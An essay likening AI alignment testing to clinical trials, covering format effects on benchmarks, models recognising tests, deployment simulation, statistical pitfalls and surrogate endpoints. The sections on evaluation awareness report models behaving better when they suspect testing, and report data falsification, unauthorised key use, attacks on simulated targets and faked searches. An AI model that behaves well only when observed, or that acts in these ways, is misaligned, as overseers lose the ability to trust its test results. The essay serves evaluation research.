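The first two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 percentage points, apparently at least partly because it changed the question. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. Gringras restored the options on 200 items for five of the models. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

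A separate experiment with five models compared multiple-choice items with open-ended versions of the same items. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 34% with options and 53% without. The least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 with options to Opus 4.6 without them. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because the experiment used an answer key to grade the multiple-choice items and another AI model to grade the open-ended ones. Even so, if a company reports only one format, its choice of format can determine which model looks best.

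The averages also hide effects that cancel out. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on the sycophancy items and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better, so the average across models barely moved. On the bias benchmark, the multi-agent scaffold's critic made models slightly more likely to say when a passage didn't contain the answer (98.6% instead of 96.8%), which counts as less biased. But when the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A lab that tested its critic only on the first kind of item would have seen a small improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

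The study has less to do with agents than its title suggests. The only tools in the ReAct scaffold were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and the model used one in less than a quarter of the runs. The near-zero effect therefore shows that the model answers a chat question in much the same way inside a simple agent loop. A model with access to a company's email and databases has opportunities to misbehave that a chat question doesn't offer. Gringras cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that safety training with human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour when models moved from chat to agentic tasks.

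Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software. The map-reduce effect remains when that model is left out, but it falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points. The benchmarks measure relatively well-understood properties, and it is not known whether tests for scheming are equally sensitive to format.

### Versions used inside the lab

A Phase III trial normally tests the molecule that the company hopes to sell. At an AI lab, employees may be using a version of a model that differs from the one described in its system card, and some models never get a public card. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that the company does not plan to release.

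OpenAI now requires models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before employees can use them widely, a rule it introduced after earlier models misbehaved in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. This closes part of the gap between testing and real use, but outside testers may still see a slightly different model from the one the public gets. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI also ran several of its own alignment tests without the safeguards that accompany the released model, which makes those tests harsher than real use. It warns that results from employees' coding tasks don't directly measure the risk among customers.

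### Models that recognise a test

In a blinded drug trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. If side effects reveal that they are taking the drug, they may report feeling better because they expect to. This is the closest medical counterpart to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, but the similarity is limited. Expectations can change how patients feel and what they report, but a tumour doesn't shrink during a trial and then grow back because the trial has ended. A model could in principle behave well only when it thinks someone is checking, and we can't estimate from the drug record how much difference that would make.

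Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test, or by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It also counted "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's overseers will grade or monitor it.

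| Measure | Real ChatGPT conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify practically every test, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. While taking the tests, it mentioned being tested much less often. A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know.

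Another method is to look at the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 29% of transcripts had internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while 9.4% were unclear. Reading only the text would have revealed awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed it in another 6.5%.

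Verbalized awareness of being tested seems to be rising. Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's test runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at its highest setting. Anthropic found significantly more of it in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Rates from different labs aren't comparable, because their tests and monitors differ.

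### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test might still behave as it normally would. Anthropic made a limited version of this argument about Claude Opus 4.6. According to Upstox, the company saw a "moderate effect" on behaviour, with the model generally more compliant when it suspected a test. But Anthropic didn't think this was hiding important problems, because it had also examined the model's internals and watched the model in pilot use.

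Researchers can check directly whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that awareness. They do this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the activations while the model runs. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which steering reduced voiced awareness of being tested from about 80% of cases to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. A system card reporting the original 0% would have been too optimistic. However, steering can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the increase may be a side effect.

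The labs have at times accepted that a model's awareness of being tested spoiled a test. OpenAI has written that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), left out the full results of one set of scenarios, which tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder and frame someone. The model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Apollo similarly concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time for testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, even though in one test Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

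Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked unrelated targets on the simulated internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the targets weren't real, the result would be weaker evidence of danger. The institute doesn't find this very reassuring, because other companies' models have wrongly decided that real systems were simulated and then attacked them.

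A high rate of test awareness doesn't show how wrong a test result is, or in which direction. A model may recognise half of its tests and still behave the same way in all of them. Another may recognise only 1%, but those may be the only tests that matter, and it may be hiding how it would otherwise act in them. Anthropic draws conclusions about deployment from an audit transcript only if the situation could plausibly arise in real use and the model would act the same way there. Labs have started to work on both conditions by taking their tests from real use.

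### Tests built from real usage

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They take a real conversation between a user and an older model, with identifying details removed, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Graders check many thousands of these replies for misbehaviour, and the share they flag is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in real use. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

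When asked whether each transcript came from a test, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. Metagaming was about equally rare in both.

This realism is harder to achieve for agents, because their actions depend on files, websites and other software. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so another AI model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code the agent had worked on, records of past tool responses and read-only access to networks. A judge then had to pick the real transcript from a pair. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, close to chance.

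The simulation was less convincing with Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mix of models. Astra's reasoning might show suspicion of a test more often in any setting, which would explain some of the difference. The judge mistook Astra's simulated transcripts for real ones 42.6% of the time.

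OpenAI's main finding from this simulation was that Astra did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as using a secret access key without permission, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in roughly 5,200 tasks. If that awareness made it hold back in 39 of them, less than 1%, that would account for the whole improvement.

When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that the awareness the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement, but it can't rule out awareness they didn't mention. The graders also relied on the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's, so they may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

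### Forecasts compared with what happened

Williams and colleagues' study is also one of the few that directly compare safety scores before release with behaviour afterwards. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

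Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, the correlation between predicted and real rates of misbehaviour was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is impressive, but it doesn't measure how well a test of alignment techniques predicts their results in real use. The correlation is across kinds of misbehaviour, some of which are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change might also score well.

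Williams and colleagues made that comparison for GPT-5.4. The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. It did better on the kinds whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11.

The researchers also checked whether each method could predict the direction of such changes. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, deployment simulation was right 12 times. OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, were right 7 times, about what chance would produce. The sample is small and covers disallowed content such as sexual material, not deception or sabotage. But companies often use tests like these to argue that a new model is safer than the last one, and here the tests were little help in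 predicting whether it would be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, even though the conversations still came from an older model's users. This suggests that test conditions can differ from real use for mundane reasons, some of which labs can fix with better engineering.

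Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method that relies on public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

Even a realistic simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million. New models also get new tools and new users, whose requests don't appear in old conversations. Williams and colleagues compared whole models, so their results don't show which training methods helped. A lab could test a technique by replaying the same conversations with two versions of a model, one trained with it and one without.

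## Small samples and picking the best result

Even a perfectly realistic test can mislead by chance. Luck can raise or lower a small trial's result considerably, and developers mostly go ahead with the candidates whose results it raised.

### How selection inflates a result

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average, and a small trial measures this with a standard error of 5 points, meaning that its estimate typically lands about 5 points from the truth. If researchers ran this trial many times, most estimates would fall between −5 and 15 points, and their average would be about 5.

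By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time with a useless drug. Here the estimate would have to reach 9.8 points. The trial's power, meaning its probability of getting a significant result given the drug's true effect, is only 17%. When the trial does succeed, the estimated effect will average about 12.5 points, 2.5 times the true one.

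If the company runs the same trial again, the second estimate will average 5 points, and the drug will seem to have got worse. Results chosen for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which is called regression to the mean. The overstatement in the first trial is called the winner's curse. *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* (Mezones-Holguín, Al-kassab-Córdova and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to auctions, where the bidders' guesses at an item's value may be right on average, but the winner is the one who overestimated it the most.

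Larger trials have less of this problem. With about eight times as many patients, the standard error would fall to 1.8 points and statistical power would rise to 80%. The average significant estimate would then be 5.6 points, close to the true effect.

### The power of medical trials

*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) estimated the power of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database, a collection of reviews of medical evidence. The true effect in any single trial is unknown, but the trial's estimate divided by its standard error equals the true effect divided by that standard error, plus random noise of a known size. The paper subtracted this noise from the spread of the observed ratios to get the spread of the true ratios, and used that to calculate power.

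| Position among trials, ranked by power | Power | Average exaggeration if the result is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 7% | 6.3 times |
| Median | 13% | 2.9 times |
| 75th percentile | 41% | 1.6 times |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 1.1 times |

Most significant results are exaggerated by less than 2.9 times, because trials with 13% power seldom produce one and most come from trials with more power. A result that only just reaches significance typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7. The finding that most trials have low power seems robust. Van Zwet and colleagues estimated that 12% of the trials had at least 80% power, and a re-analysis in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) put the share between 10.1% and 11.4%.

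Researchers normally plan for 80% or 90% power, but they have to guess the size of the effect, and they tend to guess too high. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials*, a systematic review, found that in 82% of trials the effect was smaller than the researchers had assumed. Cancer trials had the same problem to a lesser degree. According to an abstract on cancer.fr (2025), researchers in Phase III trials published in 2023 expected an average cut of 34% in the rate of death or progression, but the actual average was 28%. If planners relied on an earlier result inflated by the winner's curse, they may have made the next trial too small.

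A treatment may still work even if its second trial is disappointing. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) calculates what would happen if researchers repeated Cochrane trials exactly. If the first trial had only just reached significance, the repeat would have a 29% chance of a significant result in the same direction. It would need more than 16 times as many patients to have an 80% chance. Yet the first trial would be right about the direction of the effect 93% of the time. So we should expect many alignment techniques with marginal results to do some good, but much less than their developers reported.

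### The same drugs in Phase II and Phase III

Phase II trials are a likely place for the winner's curse because they are small and companies use them to choose which drugs to develop further. The randomised Phase II cancer trials reviewed in *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials* had a median of 100 patients.

*Comparison of efficacy discrepancy between early-phase clinical trials and phase III trials* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) matched 51 pairs of cancer immunotherapy trials. Each pair had an early-phase trial and a Phase III trial of the same treatment, for the same type of cancer, at the same point in a patient's care. The odds that a tumour would respond were 1.66 times as high in the early trials as in Phase III. If 40% of patients responded in the early trial, that ratio implies about 29% would respond in Phase III.

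Rheumatology shows a similar drop. Medicine Matters reported on a comparison of 39 rheumatoid arthritis trials, covering 17 drugs and 10,860 participants. The odds of a response were 34% to 39% higher in Phase II, depending on how much improvement counted as a response.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of this. The arthritis researchers mainly blame loose criteria for admitting patients to Phase II, according to LISAvienna's *MedUni Vienna*. Li and colleagues found a larger drop where the early trial had excluded patients with autoimmune diseases and the Phase III trial had not, although this was the only significant factor among the many they tested. When both the patients and the sample size change between phases, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

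*Perspectives on prevention of type 1 diabetes and heterogeneities* (Stene, 2025) discusses teplizumab, a drug that delays type 1 diabetes. The direct evidence for this came from a single Phase II trial with 76 participants. The investigators had wanted 144, but recruitment was slow, so they justified a smaller trial by assuming a larger effect. They found that the drug cut the rate of progression by 59% (95% confidence interval 22% to 78%). The FDA approved it, and Stene wonders whether it would be ethical to repeat the trial with a placebo.

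### Evidence that results hold up

The best counter-evidence is *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (2024). Da Costa, Neves and Amaral looked at 89 studies with more than 2,000 citations each and found suitable follow-ups for 24. The original effects were on average 1.03 times as large as the later ones (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.21), so there was no sign of systematic inflation. By their main criteria, 20 of the 24 studies replicated.

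This is encouraging, but the sample is small and unusual. Most of the follow-ups were meta-analyses, which pool several studies. These could include the original study if it supplied less than half of the patients, which makes agreement more likely. Most of the original studies were randomised trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and these tend to be large. The winner's curse should be weak in large trials, so the result doesn't conflict with the Cochrane figures.

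Social scientists have found much more shrinkage. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers. Only 49.3% of the papers replicated, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size, so their sample sizes can't explain the drop. Some of the drop is regression to the mean, because the researchers chose only positive results. Weak methods and unpublished negative results may also have contributed.

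An alignment result from a large test with one planned outcome should therefore shrink less on retesting than a result from a small test that researchers analysed in many ways.

### The best of ten training variants

An AI lab can run another thousand test prompts far more cheaply than a drug company can recruit another thousand patients. But the lab can also try many more candidates, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance.

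Suppose a lab trains ten variants of a model, each with a different version of an alignment technique. None of the versions makes any difference, and all ten models misbehave on 5% of prompts. If the lab tests each model on 200 prompts, a model will misbehave 10 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The luckiest of the ten will typically misbehave only five or six times, for an average rate of about 2.8%. The lab would report that its best technique had nearly halved misbehaviour, though users would still see the original 5%.

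With 2,000 prompts per variant, the expected best score would be about 4.3%, which is much less misleading. Keeping the prompts secret would not help. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out in its analysis of model leaderboards that this bias comes from sampling noise, so it affects private benchmarks too.

Usually some variants really are better than others, so the top scorer is a reasonable choice even though its score is too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the top scorer's expected lead over the average on new data, which is its original lead multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. If half of the variance is real, the top scorer should keep half of its lead. In the example above, none of the variance is real, so the whole lead disappears.

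A lab can fool itself even when it tests only one candidate, if it keeps every change that seems to help. Suppose a change increases misbehaviour by 1 percentage point, and the test has a standard error of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, it will appear to reduce misbehaviour by about half a point on average, and the lab will adopt a harmful change.

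### What zero failures can rule out

For the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, labs hope to see no failures. Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, the 95% upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

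A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean trials can't show that. A lab would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one in a million.

Anthropic's automated audit has 2,300 sessions per model, many more than 300 trials. If a behaviour never appeared in them, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.13% on its rate, or 1,300 cases per million. But this assumes that the sessions are independent and resemble real use. The sessions come from about 1,150 scenarios, with two sessions each. If both sessions of a scenario always had the same result, there would effectively be only 1,150 trials, and the bound would double.

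### Why thousands of prompts can be a small sample

Test prompts often come in groups. A researcher might write 20 scenarios and have a model produce 250 variations on each, for 5,000 prompts. If the model being tested behaves well in one variation of a scenario, it will probably behave well in the others, so each additional variation adds little information.

A standard formula estimates how many independent prompts such a test is equivalent to: *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of prompts, *m* is the number per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the 5,000 prompts are equivalent to about 98 independent ones. Adding scenarios would help much more than adding variations, since even infinitely many variations of the existing scenarios would only raise this to 100.

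In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured this effect on popular capability tests, using Anthropic's models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test. Because the size of the correction varies so much, researchers have to calculate it for each test.

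Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because some questions are harder for both and this shared difficulty cancels out. Having the model answer each question several times also reduces noise. In one of his examples, four answers per question cut the variance by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test.

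These methods are decades old in other fields, but AI researchers don't use them routinely. *evalci* (2026) introduced software for them in July, arguing that there was still no standard tool. It notes that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Even with a perfect set of prompts, the sample of trained models is still small. Training involves randomness, such as the order of the data, so the same technique can produce a better or worse model each time. Testing one model on 100,000 prompts is a bit like taking one patient's blood pressure 100,000 times, which gives a very precise reading for that patient but doesn't show how well the drug works in general. Suppose the rate of misbehaviour has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between training runs. If a lab compares one model trained with the technique and one trained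 without it, the difference will have a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many prompts the lab uses.

This matters a great deal if the lab plans to use the technique again on its next model, but less if it only wants to know whether the tested model is safe to release, since users will get that same model.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

An ordinary test records only whether a model misbehaved. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it will cause misbehaviour. A prompt that causes misbehaviour once in a thousand attempts would normally count as a pass, but it matters if many people send similar prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

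The researchers estimate this probability, *p*, for each prompt in a small test and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually high or low values, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

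They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

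Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. On single questions, their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A lab would most need a forecast when no prompt in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the errors were closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

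A forecast within a factor of ten is useful when a test finds no failures and would otherwise give no estimate. But the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, so the method accounts for increased use but not for changes in how people use a model. The largest sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day. And a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does as an agent.

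### Remedies

The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is a confirmatory test, a new test with a plan fixed in advance. In the example with ten variants, the lab would use the first 200 prompts to choose the winner and then report its score on new prompts, where it would average 5%. Phase III trials are the confirmatory tests for drugs, and van Zwet and Goodman note that the FDA typically wants two significant trials, or one with other supporting evidence.

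The fresh prompts should come from new scenarios, because the winner may have an advantage that is specific to the old ones. And if the lab chooses another variant whenever the winner does poorly on the confirmatory test, that test becomes part of the selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for labs that have too few prompts to use each one only once. The lab freezes a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of prompts in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In the paper's experiments, reporting the winner's original score could overstate its performance and change which system a developer would deploy.

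A lab can also correct a result without running another test, by shrinking the estimate towards what is typical. Van Zwet and colleagues used the Cochrane trials to work out how much to shrink a new trial's result, and found that the shrinkage essentially removed the winner's curse. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs including methods for discounting* examines a similar approach, in which drug developers discount a Phase II result when they plan Phase III. Both methods depend on past trials being a fair guide to the new one, which statisticians may dispute.

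AI labs have no equivalent of Cochrane to show how much to shrink a score, but a lab with ten variants can get some idea from how much their scores differ. In the example, the scores would differ by about as much as chance alone predicts, so the lab should shrink the best score most or all of the way to the average of 5%.

Neither remedy accounts for variation between training runs, which a lab can only measure by training several models with the technique and several without it. Repeating the full training of a frontier model that many times is too expensive. A lab could repeat only the last part of training or use smaller models, although results on small models may not carry over to large ones.

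Finally, a lab should decide how large a test to run before it sees any results. Otherwise, it may stop as soon as the numbers look good. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million drug trials and looked at the ones that would have stopped early because of good results. In those trials, the true benefit was about two thirds of the observed benefit. The size of the overstatement depended mainly on the number of events, such as heart attacks, rather than the number of patients. Keeping it below 5 percentage points took about 250 events. If a lab tests a model on 200 prompts and it misbehaves on 5% of them, the lab has only 10 events.

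The number of prompts the lab needs depends on the smallest improvement it wants to be able to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cut in misbehaviour from 5% to 2.5%, it needs about 900 independent prompts for each version of the model. With 200, the chance would be only 26%. For a cut from 5% to 4%, it would need about 6,700. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people using AI, recommends that new claims rest on results that a useless intervention would produce only 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Under that stricter standard, an 80% chance of detecting the cut from 5% to 2.5% would require about 1,500 prompts per version, and more if the prompts came in groups.

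## Measures that stand in for the outcome that matters

People take heart drugs to live longer, but proving that a drug prolongs life takes many patients and several years. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, something quicker to assess such as blood pressure, and expect improvements in it to lead to longer survival. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. If a drug's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on survival, a larger or more realistic trial will measure the surrogate more precisely but still won't show whether the drug prolongs life.

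### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced many extra beats. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to test whether they also saved lives.

CAST began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. All of them had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Before the main trial, they tried the drugs encainide, flecainide or moricizine while wearing a portable heart recorder. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes 2,309 patients who had done this by March 1989. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only those patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a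 placebo. Treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats, in everyone who entered the main trial.

After an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) gives the final count:

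| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and the investigators couldn't explain why. They went on testing moricizine until August 1991, when excess deaths led them to stop that part of the trial early too. If they had relied on the heart recordings alone, all three drugs would have looked successful.

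CAST covered only heart attack survivors. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied CAST's result to people with other heart conditions, without direct evidence. When a surrogate fails in one group of patients, researchers have good reason to check it in others, but it won't necessarily fail there.

### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was a drug for raising HDL, or "good" cholesterol. People with high HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks. In a trial of more than 15,000 high-risk patients, everyone took a standard cholesterol drug and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, by 25%, according to *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*. But patients taking it died at a rate 58% higher than the others (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%) and had 25% more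 cardiovascular events. The investigators ended the trial in December 2006 on the advice of its safety board.

The cause of the torcetrapib deaths remains unknown. The drug also raised blood pressure by about 5 points, which seemed an obvious explanation, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that the patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than the rest. Another possible cause is aldosterone, a hormone that affects salt balance, which the drug also raised.

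Torcetrapib's failure is more troubling than CAST in one respect, because the drug improved a measure with good evidence behind it and still did harm. It lowered LDL, and the FDA accepts lower LDL as a validated surrogate for fewer heart attacks and strokes.

### Why a good correlation can mislead

A surrogate can fail if it is a sign of the disease rather than a step by which the disease does harm. Grey hair, for example, predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't prolong life, because grey hair and death are both effects of ageing. The extra heartbeats in CAST may likewise have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart.

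Even a surrogate on the causal path may capture only part of what a drug does. If a disease harms people by several routes, a drug may block the one the surrogate measures and leave the others open. The drug may also have effects unrelated to the disease, as torcetrapib seems to have had.

Surrogates can miss benefits too. *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* (Mann, Felker and colleagues, 2025) discusses NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that doctors use to gauge heart failure. In one large trial, a drug's effect on NT-proBNP accurately predicted its benefit to patients. Another drug, empagliflozin, didn't change NT-proBNP in two trials, but in two larger ones it significantly reduced a combined count of cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays for heart failure. A company that had relied on NT-proBNP might have abandoned empagliflozin.

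### How statisticians validate a surrogate

The statistician Prentice proposed formal criteria in 1989. Call the treatment *Z*, the surrogate *S* and the true outcome *T*. The treatment has to change the surrogate, and the surrogate has to be related to the outcome. The most demanding criterion is that this relationship must be the same whichever treatment a patient receives:

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

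If a surrogate is valid, then once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they had doesn't help us predict how they will do. Extra heartbeats fail this test badly as a surrogate for encainide and flecainide. If they had captured everything the drugs did, we would expect patients on the drugs to have died less often than those on placebo.

Manyara and colleagues consider the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. One difficulty is that researchers would have to show that none of the treatment's effect bypasses the surrogate, and no trial is large enough to show that an effect is exactly zero. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about finding any good surrogate.

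A more practical method compares many trials. For each one, researchers record how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome, then check whether the two effects are correlated across trials. This trial-level correlation differs from an individual-level one, which only shows that patients with better surrogate values do better, as patients with fewer extra heartbeats did.

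Blood pressure does well on the trial-level test. Manyara and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. The size of the benefit still differed between drug classes. The trials also can't establish that lowering blood pressure by a surgical procedure on the kidney's nerves would help as much.

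With enough trials, statisticians can also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a real benefit. A drug that improves the surrogate by less may still help, but the surrogate alone isn't enough evidence that it does.

Many surrogates in use don't reach this standard. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of the surrogates had a trial-level correlation with survival of 0.7 or less, and only 23% reached 0.85. At a correlation of 0.7, a treatment's effect on the surrogate explains about half of the variation in its effect on survival.

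### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), the agency created this pathway in response to the AIDS crisis and used it 278 times up to 2021. Most of the recent approvals are for cancer drugs, usually because the drug shrank tumours or slowed their growth.

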